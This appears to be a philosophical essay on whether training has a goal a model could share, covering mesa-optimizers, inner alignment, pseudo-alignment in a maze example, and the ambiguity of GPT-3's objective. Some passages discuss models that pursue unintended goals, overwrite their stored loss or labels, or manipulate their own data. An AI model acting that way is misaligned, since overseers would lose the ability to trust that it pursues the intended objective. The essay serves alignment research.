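# Does a Training Process Have a Goal That a Learned Model Could Share?

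## What are a loss, a reward and an objective, and why ask whether training has a goal?

In training, an algorithm adjusts a machine learning model's internal numbers until the model's outputs score well by some measure. People who work on AI safety often talk about training as though it had a goal, and they worry that a model may end up with a different one. Researchers call this the inner alignment problem, and its best-known definition compares an objective inside the model with the objective of the training process. That comparison makes sense only if the training process has an objective, and it is not obvious what that objective would be. It could be a formula, a stream of scores, or something in the minds of the engineers.

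### How training changes a model

Most current AI models are neural networks, which are large mathematical functions with many adjustable numbers called parameters. A new network is useless because its parameters hold almost no information about the task. *The New Associationism* (Rothschild, 2026), a philosophical paper on what AI suggests about human learning, describes the standard way of improving a network. In the simplest case, the network is trained on labelled examples, such as photographs that people have marked "cat" or "non-cat". The network guesses the label of each photograph, and a loss function computes a number that is larger the further the guess is from the label. An algorithm called gradient descent then finds the small change to the parameters that would reduce this number fastest and makes that change. The process repeats many times.

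Let θ be all the parameters and L(θ) the average loss on the training examples. Each step replaces θ with θ − η∇L(θ). The gradient ∇L(θ) points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so subtracting it moves the parameters the opposite way. The small number η sets the size of the step.

Large language models learn in the same way, except that nobody has to write the labels. The network reads a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word), and the token that comes next in the text serves as the label. The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave that token. Suppose the network gives "mat" a probability of 0.20 after "the cat sat on the", and the text continues with "mat". The loss on that token is about 1.61. If a gradient step raises the probability to 0.25, the loss falls to about 1.39.

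Rothschild distinguishes this slow adjustment from the fast processing that happens when people later use the trained network. In ordinary use, the parameters stay fixed and the model runs without the loss function, which is part of the training set-up.

The training examples are also only a sample. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) treats them as draws from a data distribution, meaning all possible cases and how often each occurs, and assumes that new cases come from the same distribution. A network generalises well if its average loss over the distribution is not much larger than its average loss on the sample. If it is much larger, the network has overfitted, meaning it has memorised its examples and does badly on others. The distribution that the training data come from is usually called the training distribution. The assumption that new cases will come from it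 too is convenient but doubtful. The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger said in a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP that it basically does not hold in practice, partly because the date advances.

### Reward, policy and return

Reinforcement learning is the family of methods for the many tasks where nobody can supply the right answer for each situation but somebody can score the results. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, uses the example of a thermostat that has to learn to keep a room at 70°F. At each moment, the state is the current temperature and the action is to have the heater on or off. The reward function gives +1 if the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. At first the thermostat flips the heater on and off at random. Over many rounds of trial and error, the learning algorithm changes the policy, which is the mapping from states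 to actions, so that it collects more reward. The resulting policy might be to turn the heater on whenever the room is below 70°F and off otherwise.

In this example, the reward function is a rule that assigns a score even to temperatures the room never reaches during training. The reward signal is the series of ones and zeros that the thermostat receives while it is learning. The policy is what remains when the learning stops, and it refers to a temperature, not a score.

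The learning algorithm raises the expected return, which is the average total reward over an episode. Later rewards usually count for less. Lambert writes the return as the sum of γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) over the time steps t, where r(sₜ, aₜ) is the reward for taking action aₜ in state sₜ and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.9, three rewards of 1 in a row contribute 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71. The average is taken over the episodes that a given policy would produce in a given environment, so a thermostat policy can have a high expected return in a small room and a low one in a draughty hall, even with the same reward function.

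Developers of language models combine several of these methods. In the recipes that Lambert describes, the network first learns to predict text and then learns from examples of instructions with suitable responses. Next, people state which responses they prefer, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict their preferences. Reinforcement learning then raises the first network's score according to the reward model, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started. Newer recipes add a further round of reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and code. "The goal of training" is a loose phrase for such a model, because four or more criteria have shaped the same parameters, and one of them is the output of a trained network.

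### Purposes, goals and bottle caps

Much of the vocabulary for discussing what trained models aim at comes from Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They distinguish a system's purpose, which is what it "is optimized to do", from its goal, which is what the system itself optimises for. Every AI system has a purpose in this sense, but it may not have a goal.

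Their example is a bottle cap. The cap keeps water in the bottle, but it does not search for ways to do so. A person searched through possible tools for one that would hold water, and found the cap. So the cap has a purpose but no goal. They put image classifiers in roughly the same position. Gradient descent has optimised the network for low error, but the network generally does not run any optimisation of its own.

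"Risks from Learned Optimization" sets a strict test for having a goal. It counts a system as an optimizer if the system internally searches through possible outputs, plans or policies for those that score high on an objective explicitly represented within it. The test depends on internal structure rather than behaviour. If one network finds its way through a maze by comparing possible routes, and another takes the same route by following a set of habits, only the first is an optimizer. On AXRP, Hubinger defended this choice by arguing that the two kinds of network can look identical in training and then behave very differently in new situations. A definition based only on behaviour in training would not distinguish them.

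According to Hubinger and colleagues, learning algorithms pass the test because they search through possible parameters and improve them with respect to some objective. The optimizer behind the bottle cap was a person who presumably wanted, in the ordinary sense, to keep water in a bottle, whereas the optimizer behind the image classifier is a procedure for calculating gradients. Hubinger and colleagues describe both products as optimized for something, but they do not ask whether "purpose" means the same thing in the two cases.

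### Base objectives and mesa-objectives

A learning algorithm can in principle produce a network that is itself an optimizer. Hubinger and colleagues call the learning algorithm the base optimizer, and the criterion it uses to select between possible models the base objective. They call the network a mesa-optimizer, and the criterion it uses to rank its own options the mesa-objective. ("Mesa" is meant as the opposite of "meta", so it refers to one level below instead of one level above.) Programmers directly control the base objective, since they either write it down or train a model to supply it. The mesa-objective, which they do not write, is whatever objective training happened to find that led to good scores. A network that does not search among options has no mesa-objective.

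Hubinger and colleagues express the relation between the two objectives as a pair of nested choices, on the simplifying assumption that the mesa-optimizer finds the best policy by its own lights:

- The network with parameters θ follows the policy π(θ) that maximises the expected value of its mesa-objective.
- Training selects the parameters θ* for which the expected value of the base objective, applied to π(θ), is highest.

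The mesa-objective affects selection only through the policy, so two networks with different objectives and the same behaviour in training get the same score. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate this with a lamp that can only be turned on by pressing a button, and that comes on ten seconds after the press. Suppose the base objective depends only on the lamp. An agent that maximises lamplight and an agent that maximises button presses will both press the button as often as they can, so the base objective gives no reason to select one over the other.

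"Risks from Learned Optimization" adds a third term, the behavioural objective, which is what a system's behaviour appears to optimise, whatever happens inside it. Formally, it is the objective that a perfect version of inverse reinforcement learning (inferring a reward function from observed behaviour) would recover. Almost anything trivially has a behavioural objective, since even a bottle cap can be described as optimising for behaving like a bottle cap. The term is more useful for systems such as OpenAI Five, a group of agents that OpenAI trained to play the video game Dota 2 at a roughly professional level. Hubinger said on AXRP that these agents clearly behaved as though they were trying to win. The guess in the interview was that they were still largely a "grab bag of heuristics", with no coherent internal objective. If so, winning was the agents' purpose, in the sense that gradient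 descent selected the heuristics because they led to wins, but it was not a goal the agents had.

### Two alignment problems and a maze

Hubinger and colleagues divide the problem of getting a model to do what people want into two parts. Outer alignment is the match between the base objective and the intended goal, which is what the model's builders want it to do or pursue. Inner alignment is the match between the mesa-objective and the base objective. These definitions became standard, and surveys such as *Large Language Model Alignment* (2023) repeat them almost unchanged.

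A mesa-optimizer can match the base objective in training and fail to match it elsewhere. Hubinger and colleagues call it robustly aligned if the two objectives agree across distributions, and pseudo-aligned if they agree on the training data but not across the situations the model may meet later. Their toy example is a maze. An agent receives a reward of 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise, and in every training maze the door happens to be red. An objective of reaching something red would have earned exactly the same rewards. Now put the trained agent into mazes where the doors are blue and where there are red objects that are not doors. The two objectives come apart:

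| What the agent reaches | Score for "reach a door" | Score for "reach something red" |
|---|---|---|
| A red door, as in training | 1 | 1 |
| A blue door | 1 | 0 |
| A red object that is not a door | 0 | 1 |

The agent might go to the blue door (robust alignment), go to the red object (pseudo-alignment), or wander aimlessly, having failed to generalise at all. Hubinger and colleagues are mainly concerned about the agent that goes to the red object, because it has kept its skill at getting through mazes and uses it to pursue a goal nobody intended.

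### What the definition takes for granted

This agent counts as pseudo-aligned because the middle column of the table gives a base objective that covers blue doors, and the agent's own objective differs from it there. But suppose we had only the record of training, a long series of mazes in which each maze had a red door and the agent scored 1 whenever it reached that door. Those scores fit both columns equally well, so we couldn't tell from them whether an agent that walks past a blue door to reach a red object has departed from its training objective or followed it.

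So the definition of inner alignment needs a base objective that is definite enough to compare with the model's own, including in situations that never came up in training. Daniel Kokotajlo raised the difficulty in a 2021 forum post about the language model GPT-3, *What exactly is GPT-3's base objective*, which notes that if the base objective makes sense only for the training data, inner alignment failure is impossible by definition. (Some later definitions of inner alignment avoid the comparison altogether.)

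The base objective also has to be one identifiable thing, but Hubinger and colleagues are fairly loose about which thing it is in their 2019 paper. They define it as the criterion by which the base optimizer selects between systems. They say that in reinforcement learning it is generally the expected return, but in the maze they equate it with the reward function. Elsewhere it can be the negative of the loss or "simply some fitness function", and in their analogy with biological evolution it is genetic fitness. This looseness is harmless for many purposes, but a reward function scores what happens in one maze, while an expected return is an average over all the mazes an agent would meet, so it depends on which mazes those are. An agent whose objective matched the reward function would therefore have a different objective from an agent whose objective matched the expected return on the training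 mazes.

The choice also affects how we diagnose a failure. If the base objective is to reach a door, and the builders wanted an agent that reaches doors, then an agent that goes for red objects instead is a failure of inner alignment, not outer alignment. If the base objective were whatever the builders intended, outer alignment would hold automatically, and every failure of a mesa-optimizer's objective would be a failure of inner alignment.

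### The candidates

There are at least five things that people might have in mind when they speak of the goal of training. In the red-door maze they look like this:

- The goal could be the reward function, the rule that gives 1 for reaching a door and 0 for anything else. In supervised learning the loss function takes its place.
- It could be the reward signal, the scores that actually arrive during training, in which case an agent that shared the goal would pursue the scores and treat doors as a means of getting them.
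- It could be selection itself: training favours some parameters over others, and the goal would be to be the kind of model that it keeps.
- It could be a function that training confers on the agent, in something like the sense in which a heart is for pumping blood, so that the agent is for whatever explains why training kept its behaviour.
- Or it could be the intention of the designers, who may have wanted an agent that finds doors, or one that finds the way out, and may never have thought about blue doors.

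We can ask two questions about each candidate. One is whether training really has this as its goal, or is only a process that people can describe in that way. The other is whether a model could have the same goal. A yes to one does not guarantee a yes to the other. Training might have a goal only in the thin sense in which a bottle cap has a purpose, and it would then be unclear what it meant for an agent to adopt that goal as its own. Or an agent might go to doors of every colour, as its designers hoped, even though the process that produced it had no goal. Its objective would then match the designers' intention, and there would be no separate goal of training for it to share.

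## Is the training algorithm itself trying to achieve anything?

People naturally describe gradient descent as trying to minimise the loss. Whether this is literally true depends on what counts as trying, and philosophers and AI researchers have proposed several tests. Gradient descent passes the least demanding tests, but so do trees and balls rolling downhill. It does worse on tests that require something like choosing an action for its effects. Even when gradient descent passes a test, the goal it has under that test is not always the loss function the programmers wrote.

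### Selection and control

Hubinger and colleagues count a learning algorithm as an optimizer because it searches through possible parameters for ones that score well. In *Selection vs Control*, a 2019 forum post written in response, Abram Demski argues that people use "optimizer" for two very different kinds of process. A selection process can try any candidate in a set, gets a score for each one it tries, and continues until it has a good one. Demski's standard example is simulated annealing, an algorithm that makes random changes to a candidate solution and gradually becomes stricter about which changes it keeps. Only the final output matters, and trying a bad candidate does not make the next one worse. A control process gets only one run. A heat-seeking missile, for example, reads its sensors and adjusts its course, and if it turns the wrong way, it cannot go back and try the other.

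Thermostats, plants and guided missiles are all controllers in this sense. A plant behaves in complex ways in a complex environment, although no part of it represents a target. The definition of an optimizer in "Risks from Learned Optimization" excludes these systems because they need not search through options. A chess program is a controller that also searches. It plays each game once, and every move counts, but it chooses each move by searching through many possible ones.

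Demski puts stochastic gradient descent (the usual version, which estimates the slope from a small random batch of examples at each step) on the selection side. That seems right for ordinary training, because developers do not mind how badly a network performs in its first thousand steps, and a given set of parameters has the same loss on the training examples however the algorithm reached it. But gradient descent only moves to parameters close to the current ones, and Demski compares this kind of local search to using a controller inside a search. The distinction is also less clear when a company keeps training a model that customers already use, because every intermediate version then has consequences.

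Demski's simplest example of a selection process is a filter that accepts some items and rejects others. A sieve does this without trying to collect pebbles. Gradient descent is far more powerful than a sieve because each step starts where the last one ended, but it is not obvious why repetition would make it more purposeful. Natural selection also repeats, and it has no foresight. Demski ends by suggesting that selection and control may be two ways of analysing a system rather than two kinds of system. If so, we cannot tell whether gradient descent has aims by classifying it as one or the other.

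### Getting back on course

In *The ground of optimization*, Alex Flint (2020) defines an optimizing system by how it behaves, regardless of what goes on inside it. Such a system tends to move from a wide range of starting configurations towards a much smaller target set, and still does so if something knocks it off course. A team building a house qualifies, because the builders would replace a wall that somebody removed overnight. Nudging one of the billiard balls bouncing around a table changes where they come to rest, so they don't qualify.

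One of Flint's main examples is a short program that uses gradient descent to find the square root of two by minimising (x² − 2)². It starts at x = 1, where the slope is −4, so with a step size of 0.001 it moves to 1.004, and eventually it reaches 1.414. If someone interrupts the program and overwrites x with 3, the slope there is 84, the next value is 2.916, and the program still converges to 1.414. Most programs would crash or give a wrong answer after tampering like this.

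The program recovers from fewer changes to x than Flint's description of the example suggests. If we overwrite x with −3, the program settles at −1.414, which is an equally good minimum but the wrong answer. If we overwrite it with 0, the program stops there because the slope is zero. If we overwrite it with 23, each step overshoots by more than the last and x grows without limit. Training a network is probably similar. If we scrambled some of the parameters halfway through, the loss would usually come down again, though to a different set of parameters, but it would not come down if we scrambled the code.

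Gradient descent passes Flint's test within limits, but so does a ball rolling to the bottom of a valley. Flint treats optimization as a matter of degree, and a robot that pushes the ball to the bottom is more of an optimizer than the ball alone because it can get the ball over a barrier. Flint also asks how small a change would redirect the system towards a different target. Gradient descent is easier to redirect than the ball, since changing one sign in the code makes it increase the loss, while the ball would need a different valley.

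This account conflicts with how people usually think about goals, because it defines the target set as wherever the system reliably ends up. Suppose training keeps getting stuck in a mediocre local minimum, where every small change to the parameters makes the loss worse, although some distant set of parameters would be much better. That minimum belongs to the target set, so on this account training has not fallen short of its goal when it gets stuck there.

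### Whether it is useful to talk this way

The philosopher Daniel Dennett takes a more relaxed approach, which *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) applies to artificial agents. Dennett distinguishes three stances towards a system, in which we consider its physical make-up, what it is designed to do, or the beliefs and desires that would make sense of its behaviour. Treating a system as an agent means taking the third, the intentional stance, which is justified by its usefulness.

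Abel and colleagues point out that every system with outputs fits some goal, so whether we attribute a goal to a system has to depend largely on whether doing so is useful. We can read a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20° as having the goal of setting it to 20°, and a rock as having the goal of rolling downhill. The same problem arises formally in inverse reinforcement learning, where a reward function that gives zero for everything is consistent with any behaviour because it makes every action equally good. Abel and colleagues conclude that whether a system has a goal depends on an arbitrary choice of standard. "Arbitrary" seems too strong to me as a general verdict on Dennett's approach, because it is a fact about the system that some descriptions let us predict it better than others.

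We do not need the intentional stance to predict a single step of gradient descent, because the formula gives the next parameters exactly. But nobody can work through a million updates to billions of parameters by hand, and "training will find whatever lowers the loss" is often a good forecast. For example, if every X-ray of a sick patient came from the same machine, an engineer who thinks this way will expect the network to learn to recognise the machine. Dennett's approach therefore gives a decent case for saying that training aims at low loss, but the case is weaker than it looks because the forecast also fails in predictable ways. Gradient descent misses some easy routes to low loss that a system that wanted low loss would take.

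### The algorithm, the policy or both

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent more strictly, as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe reduces the flow very well, but it would not adapt if the pipe were wider, so it is not an agent.

The main example is a mouse that starts between two squares and can go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse reaches the square it chose with probability 0.75. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Going right therefore gives the mouse a 70% chance of getting the cheese, and going left gives it 30%. Suppose we change the probability that the cheese is on the right to 0.1 and let the mouse learn this over repeated trials. If it switches to going left, that is evidence that it was going right to get the cheese.

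Whether a trained model counts as an agent depends largely on whether it can find out that its actions have different effects. Kenton and colleagues consider a thermostat whose heater has been replaced with a cooler. The thermostat keeps making the room colder, but its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change. So the thermostat is not an agent, but the thermostat together with the process that created it is. They apply the same reasoning to reinforcement learning, where the training process counts as an agent and the frozen policy generally does not. In the red-door maze, if the reward is now given for reaching a wall, the policy we have already trained will keep going to doors, but training again under the new rule will produce a policy that goes to walls.

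The agent is best understood as the policy and the training algorithm together, and only while training is running. The frozen policy fails the test. The algorithm on its own seems to fail too, since the rule "subtract the step size times the gradient" stays the same whatever the reward is. Together they adapt, because the algorithm keeps changing the policy in response to the rewards the policy gets. But a frozen policy that can remember what happened a minute ago, or read a message explaining that the heater now cools, may change its behaviour without any change in its parameters. It would then pass the test by itself.

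The test also identifies a goal. Kenton and colleagues distinguish what a system pursues for its own sake from what it pursues as a means by considering what happens when the connection between the two breaks. If reaching doors no longer led to reward, retraining would stop producing agents that look for doors, so doors are a means and reward is the goal. However, the result depends on which variables we include in the model. If we leave out a system's real objective, the method labels whatever feeds directly into that objective as the objective instead. Given a diagram of the maze with doors but no rewards, it would therefore identify reaching doors as the goal. The number of agents can also change with the level of detail. In an actor-critic system, one component chooses actions and another predicts how much reward they will bring. A detailed diagram of this system contains two agents with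 different objectives, while a coarser diagram contains one. Kenton and colleagues accept that their classifications depend on the choice of variables. The test therefore fairly clearly classifies training as goal-directed, but it cannot settle by itself whether the goal is reaching doors or getting reward.

### Ways of lowering the loss that gradient descent misses

We could also apply the test to the algorithm's own "actions", its changes to the parameters, by asking whether gradient descent would make different changes if they had different effects. It would if they had a different effect on the loss for the current examples, because the gradient measures that effect. Other effects make no difference. Gradient descent does not compare where different sequences of updates would lead, and it never raises the loss now in order to reach a lower one later. (The loss does sometimes rise in training,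 but this happens because a step overshot or a batch was unrepresentative.) Gradient descent also never lowers the loss by making the data easier, except by accident.

Demski's *Partial Agency* (2019) explains why training does not generally teach a network to sacrifice accuracy on one question to make later questions easier. Suppose a slightly worse answer to one question could make the next so much easier that the total loss would fall. The gradient for the first question reflects only the error on that question, so it still pushes against the worse answer. Success on the second question strengthens the parameters that produced the second answer, which are not generally the ones that made the question easy. Manipulation can survive if the same parameters do both, but Demski expects this to be fragile. Demski thinks the limitation is good, because we want predictions to fit the world and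 not the other way round. Reinforcement learning is different because it explicitly gives earlier actions credit for later rewards.

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, tested this with a very simple learner. At each step it predicts two random numbers, A and B, which are both zero on average, so the best guess for each is zero. But if its guess for B is above 0.5, A will be exactly zero at the next step and so perfectly predictable. B has a variance of 1, so guessing 0.5 instead of 0 raises the average squared error on B from 1 to 1.25. In return, the average squared error on A at the next step can fall from A's variance to zero. If that variance is well above 0.25, exploiting this lowers the total error.

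Plain stochastic gradient descent did not use the loophole, because the slope of the current loss always pushes the guess back towards zero. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which trains several learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best. With this addition, the learners often used the loophole. The loss function had not changed, but the outer loop compares learners after their guesses have taken effect, so it favours any that have made their own task easier. In a simulated news recommender, adding population-based training made users' interests drift earlier, faster and further.

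Two training procedures had the same loss function and could have reduced it in the same way, but only one did. Predicting which one would requires knowing how each procedure assigns credit, which the loss function doesn't specify. I find this the most convincing evidence against treating the loss function as the algorithm's goal.

The same gap appears when companies retrain a model on data that it has influenced. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo et al., 2020) distinguishes between stable and optimal models. A stable model is the best predictor of the data it brings about, so retraining doesn't change it. An optimal model has the lowest loss when we measure each model on the data that it would bring about. If retraining settles on a model, that model is stable but not necessarily optimal.

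Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, uses the example of a video platform that shows a video more prominently if it predicts a long watch time, which makes people watch it for longer. If a video would get 6 minutes on its quality alone and each predicted minute adds 0.4 minutes, retraining from a prediction of zero gives 6, then 8.4, then 9.36, and approaches 10, where the prediction and the outcome agree. It would approach 10 from any other starting prediction too, so this is a good example of an optimizing system in Flint's sense. But no round of retraining compares the outcomes that different predictions would bring about. *The Limitations of Model Retraining in the Face of Performativity* (2024) shows that even under very simple shifts in the data, the stable model can be much worse than the optimal one. The loophole experiment has the same structure, since guessing zero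 is stable but guessing slightly more than 0.5 can give a lower loss in the long run.

A trained model might still tamper with its data, even if the algorithm that trained it has no tendency to do so. In the discussion of *Partial Agency*, Wei Dai objected that gradient descent might produce a model that itself pursues low loss and, once it is capable enough, overwrites the stored loss or the label.

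### The path that gradient descent follows

Gradient descent's finite step size is another reason to doubt that it simply minimises the loss it is given. Infinitely small steps, each in the steepest downhill direction at that point, would follow a path called gradient flow. Gradient descent takes steps of a finite size h. It measures the slope at the start of each step and keeps going in that direction even as the slope changes, so it leaves the path.

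Barrett and Dherin (2020), in *Implicit Gradient Regularization*, worked out which smooth path the steps stay close to. It is the gradient flow of a slightly different function,

L̃ = L + (h/4)‖∇L‖²,

where ‖∇L‖² is the squared length of the gradient, a measure of how steep the loss is. To see where the extra term comes from, compare one step with the flow over the same time h. The step moves the parameters by −h∇L. The flow moves them by −h∇L + (h²/2)H∇L, plus smaller terms, where H is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the slope changes. The difference is −(h²/2)H∇L. Since the gradient of ‖∇L‖² is 2H∇L, adding (h/4)‖∇L‖² to the loss shifts the flow by exactly this amount. The error in each step is then of order h³ instead of h².

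A network with a single parameter θ and the loss L = ½λθ², where λ = 2, has gradient 2θ. With a step size of h = 0.1, one step takes θ to θ − 0.1 × 2θ = 0.8θ. The flow of L multiplies θ by e^(−0.2), or about 0.819. The modified loss is θ² + 0.025 × (2θ)² = 1.1θ², and its flow multiplies θ by e^(−0.22), or about 0.803. The table shows the same calculation with a smaller step.

| Step size h | One step of gradient descent | Flow of L | Flow of the modified loss |
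|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.800 | 0.819 | 0.803 |
| 0.05 | 0.9000 | 0.9048 | 0.9003 |

Halving the step size cuts the plain flow's error to about a quarter and the modified flow's error to about an eighth, as the theory predicts.

In this example only the speed differs, and θ goes to zero in every case. The path matters more in networks with more parameters than they need, because these usually have many equally good minima. Barrett and Dherin illustrate this with a model that predicts y as a × b × x. If the only data point is x = 1, y = 1, then any a and b whose product is 1 fit it perfectly, including a = 4, b = 0.25 and a = 1, b = 1. They found that larger steps led to solutions with smaller values of a² + b², where the loss surface is flatter. In image classifiers, larger steps also led to flatter regions and better accuracy on new images. Adding the gradient penalty to the loss explicitly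 improved accuracy too, which suggests that the benefit of larger steps comes at least partly from the penalty.

### Which function is the real goal?

Gradient flow on the modified loss predicts the path of gradient descent better than gradient flow on L does, and the modified loss helps explain which solutions training finds. This might suggest that gradient descent is really minimising the modified loss.

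But the extra term only appears when we compare gradient descent with a continuous flow. *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (2026) points out that it disappears if we compare gradient descent with the ordinary step −h∇L, because each step is exactly a step down the slope of the original loss. The modified loss also includes only the first correction in a series. In the one-parameter example, we can describe the same sequence of parameter values as discrete steps on θ², approximately as a smooth flow on 1.1θ², or exactly as a smooth flow on 1.116θ². I do not see what would make one of these the real goal.

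The modified loss also depends on settings that we would not normally consider part of a goal. Developers often reduce the step size during training, which would mean that the goal keeps changing. Many also use momentum, which adds a fraction β of the previous step to each new one. According to *Implicit Regularization of Mini-Batch Training in Graph Neural Networks* (2026), momentum multiplies the extra term by (1 + β)/(1 − β), which is 19 when β is 0.9. Other algorithms modify the loss differently. Cattaneo and Shigida (2025), in *How Memory in Optimization Algorithms Implicitly Modifies the Loss*, found that the memory of past steps in AdamW, a common training algorithm, counteracts this kind of regularisation, and that the memory in Lion, another algorithm, does not.

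The modified loss also does not score flat minima better than sharp ones. The extra term is zero wherever the gradient is zero, so a = 4, b = 0.25 and a = 1, b = 1 get the same score on both versions of the loss. Training with larger steps ends up at flatter solutions because of the route it takes. If a goal is a ranking of outcomes, neither function explains which perfect fit training reaches.

Edouard Harris (2020), in *Defining capability and alignment in gradient descent*, argued that gradient descent has a different "true objective", which is to minimise G, the sum of the sizes of the loss's slopes across all parameters. Harris reasoned that gradient descent stops wherever the gradient is zero, whether at the best minimum, a poor one, or a saddle point, which is a flat point from which the loss falls in some directions and rises in others. On this view, the human designer is the base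 optimizer, with the loss as the objective, and gradient descent is a mesa-optimizer whose objective is G.

Harris then defined an optimizer's capability as the average change in its objective over an infinitely long run, and alignment as the total change in the loss divided by the total change in G. Suppose two training runs both start with a loss of 2 and a G of 1. In both, G goes to zero, but the loss ends at 0 in the first and at 1 in the second. The two runs are equally capable of shrinking the gradient, but the first has an alignment of 2 and the second has 1. Harris noted the odd consequence that adding neurons to a network improves the alignment of gradient descent but not its capability, since the gradient may go to zero just as well in a small network.

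A commenter replied that it might be better to look for stable equilibria and call them that. Harris granted that G was not unique, which is a problem for the definitions because doubling G halves every alignment score. Harris later wrote that the formula for G was wrong. A simple example shows why it cannot describe the whole process. Suppose the loss is cos θ and training starts at θ = 0.1, just beside a peak. Small steps of gradient descent move θ away from the peak and towards the trough at θ = π. The loss falls all the way, but the size of the gradient first grows from about 0.1 to 1, then shrinks towards zero. A process that was trying to shrink the gradient would have gone back to the peak, where the gradient is zero.

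The original loss does better than G in this example. It also has an advantage over both G and the modified loss, because the programmers chose it and the algorithm computes every step from its slope. This is a good reason to mention the original loss when explaining what gradient descent does, but a weaker reason to think that gradient descent aims at a low loss. The algorithm will stop at a poor minimum, and it won't change the data even when doing so would easily reduce the loss.

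## If the loss function is the goal, what does it say about cases outside the training data?

Suppose we set aside doubts about whether gradient descent aims at anything and call the loss function the goal. Models with different goals can behave alike in training, so to find out whether a model shares this goal, we have to look at situations that never came up in training. We then need to know what would count as a low loss in those situations. Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 question about the base objective of GPT-3 shows that this can be unclear even when the loss has a short formula and the developers have published a description of their data.

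### Four readings of "predict the next word"

OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, after training it to predict the next token with the usual loss for language models. Kokotajlo listed four ways of stating the objective of this training:

- The plain reading is to predict the next word.
- The web-text reading is to predict the next word as if the text were typical internet text from 2019.
- The dataset reading is to predict it as if the text were a random sample from the dataset that OpenAI assembled, drawn with the weights that OpenAI chose.
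- The seen-text reading is to predict it as if the text were a random sample from exactly what GPT-3 saw during training, weighted to match what it saw.

The dataset and seen-text readings refer to quite different bodies of text, although they sound almost the same. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020) reports that the dataset held about 499 billion tokens and that GPT-3 trained on 300 billion. OpenAI deliberately drew more often on the sources it considered better. Wikipedia made up about 0.6% of the dataset but 3% of the training mix, so GPT-3 trained on it 3.4 times over. A filtered crawl of the web made up 82% of the dataset but only 60% of the mix, so GPT-3 trained on at most 180 billion of the crawl's 410 billion tokens. Counting the unused part of one of the book collections as well, at least half of the dataset had no effect on GPT-3.

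Kokotajlo thought the dataset reading was in some sense better than the plain and web-text readings, because it is closer to what OpenAI did. But the same reasoning favours the seen-text reading over the dataset reading. Both also leave undefined how well GPT-3 does on any prompt outside the dataset, which is a serious problem.

On the dataset reading, the ideal probability for a token x after a prompt c is the (weighted) number of times x follows c in the dataset, divided by the number of times c occurs. If c never occurs, this is zero divided by zero, which is undefined. Most long prompts never occur in the dataset, and GPT-3 could process up to 2,048 tokens at once.

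The formula also gives strange results for text that does occur. If a long passage appears only once, the ideal prediction gives a probability of 1 to the token that followed it and 0 to everything else. A lookup table that had memorised the training text would therefore meet the seen-text objective as well as anything could, although engineers would normally say it had overfitted. A model that spread its probability sensibly over several plausible words would score worse.

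This matters for inner alignment because a pseudo-aligned model, as Hubinger and colleagues define it, departs from the base objective on data outside training. If the base objective has no values on such data, a model can neither agree nor disagree with it there, so robust alignment and pseudo-alignment are both impossible by definition. The impossibility of pseudo-alignment would therefore be no reassurance about GPT-3 or any other model.

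### Three answers for one prompt

Suppose a biologist writes an article with the sentence "Our goldfish remembered the lever for about three months." We give a language model everything up to "three" and look at its next word. Many web pages repeat the myth that goldfish have a three-second memory, so the model gives "seconds" a probability of 0.7 and "months" a probability of 0.2. The sentence does not occur in the training data. The model's loss on this word depends on the reading:

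| Reading | Word that counts as correct | Loss in nats |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | "months", which is true and is what the biologist wrote | −ln 0.2 = 1.61 |
| Web text | "seconds", as on a typical page | −ln 0.7 = 0.36 |
| Dataset | none | undefined |
| Seen text | none | undefined |

(A nat is the unit of loss when we use natural logarithms.) The plain and web-text readings also differ on which changes count as improvements. If the model's probabilities changed to 0.8 for "seconds" and 0.1 for "months", its loss would fall to 0.22 nats on the web-text reading and rise to 2.30 nats on the plain one.

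If a model were trying to predict typical web text, it would be inner aligned on the web-text reading and misaligned on the plain reading. On the dataset reading, the question would have no answer for this prompt. The plain reading looks safest here only because the biologist had already written the next word. If a user had made up the sentence and stopped at "three", there would be no next word to compare with the model's guess. This is normal when people use a language model, because they want it to write something that doesn't exist yet.

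### Many functions fit the same scores

The same difficulty arises for any loss function L and any finite set of training cases, whether or not they involve text. We can define another function, L′, that equals L on all those cases, whatever the model outputs, and has any values we like everywhere else. Each step of gradient descent uses only the slope of the loss on training cases. If we train two copies of a network from the same starting point and with the same batches, one on L and one on L′, we will therefore get identical networks, and no test of them could tell us which function we had used.

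This resembles a puzzle about rules that the philosopher Saul Kripke found in Wittgenstein. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization* (Barman, Naim and Asher, 2026) applies it to language models. In the puzzle, somebody who has only ever added numbers below 57 has to work out 68 + 57. We expect the answer 125, but everything this person has done so far also fits a different rule, which Kripke called "quus". Quus gives the ordinary sum if both numbers are below 57, and otherwise gives 5. The past sums don't show which of the two rules the person was following.

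Language models trained on addition behave a little as if they had learned something like quus. Barman and colleagues found that models were almost perfect on numbers of the lengths used in training, but that accuracy collapsed on longer ones. Several methods from the literature extended the range, sometimes by a lot, but did not eliminate the collapse.

In ordinary conversation, it seems right to me to call this a failure to learn addition, but we can do so because we already know what addition is. The training scores alone do not make 125 right and 5 wrong, just as they do not make the blue door right in the red-door maze. The standard comes from somewhere else, probably from what the people who set up the training intended.

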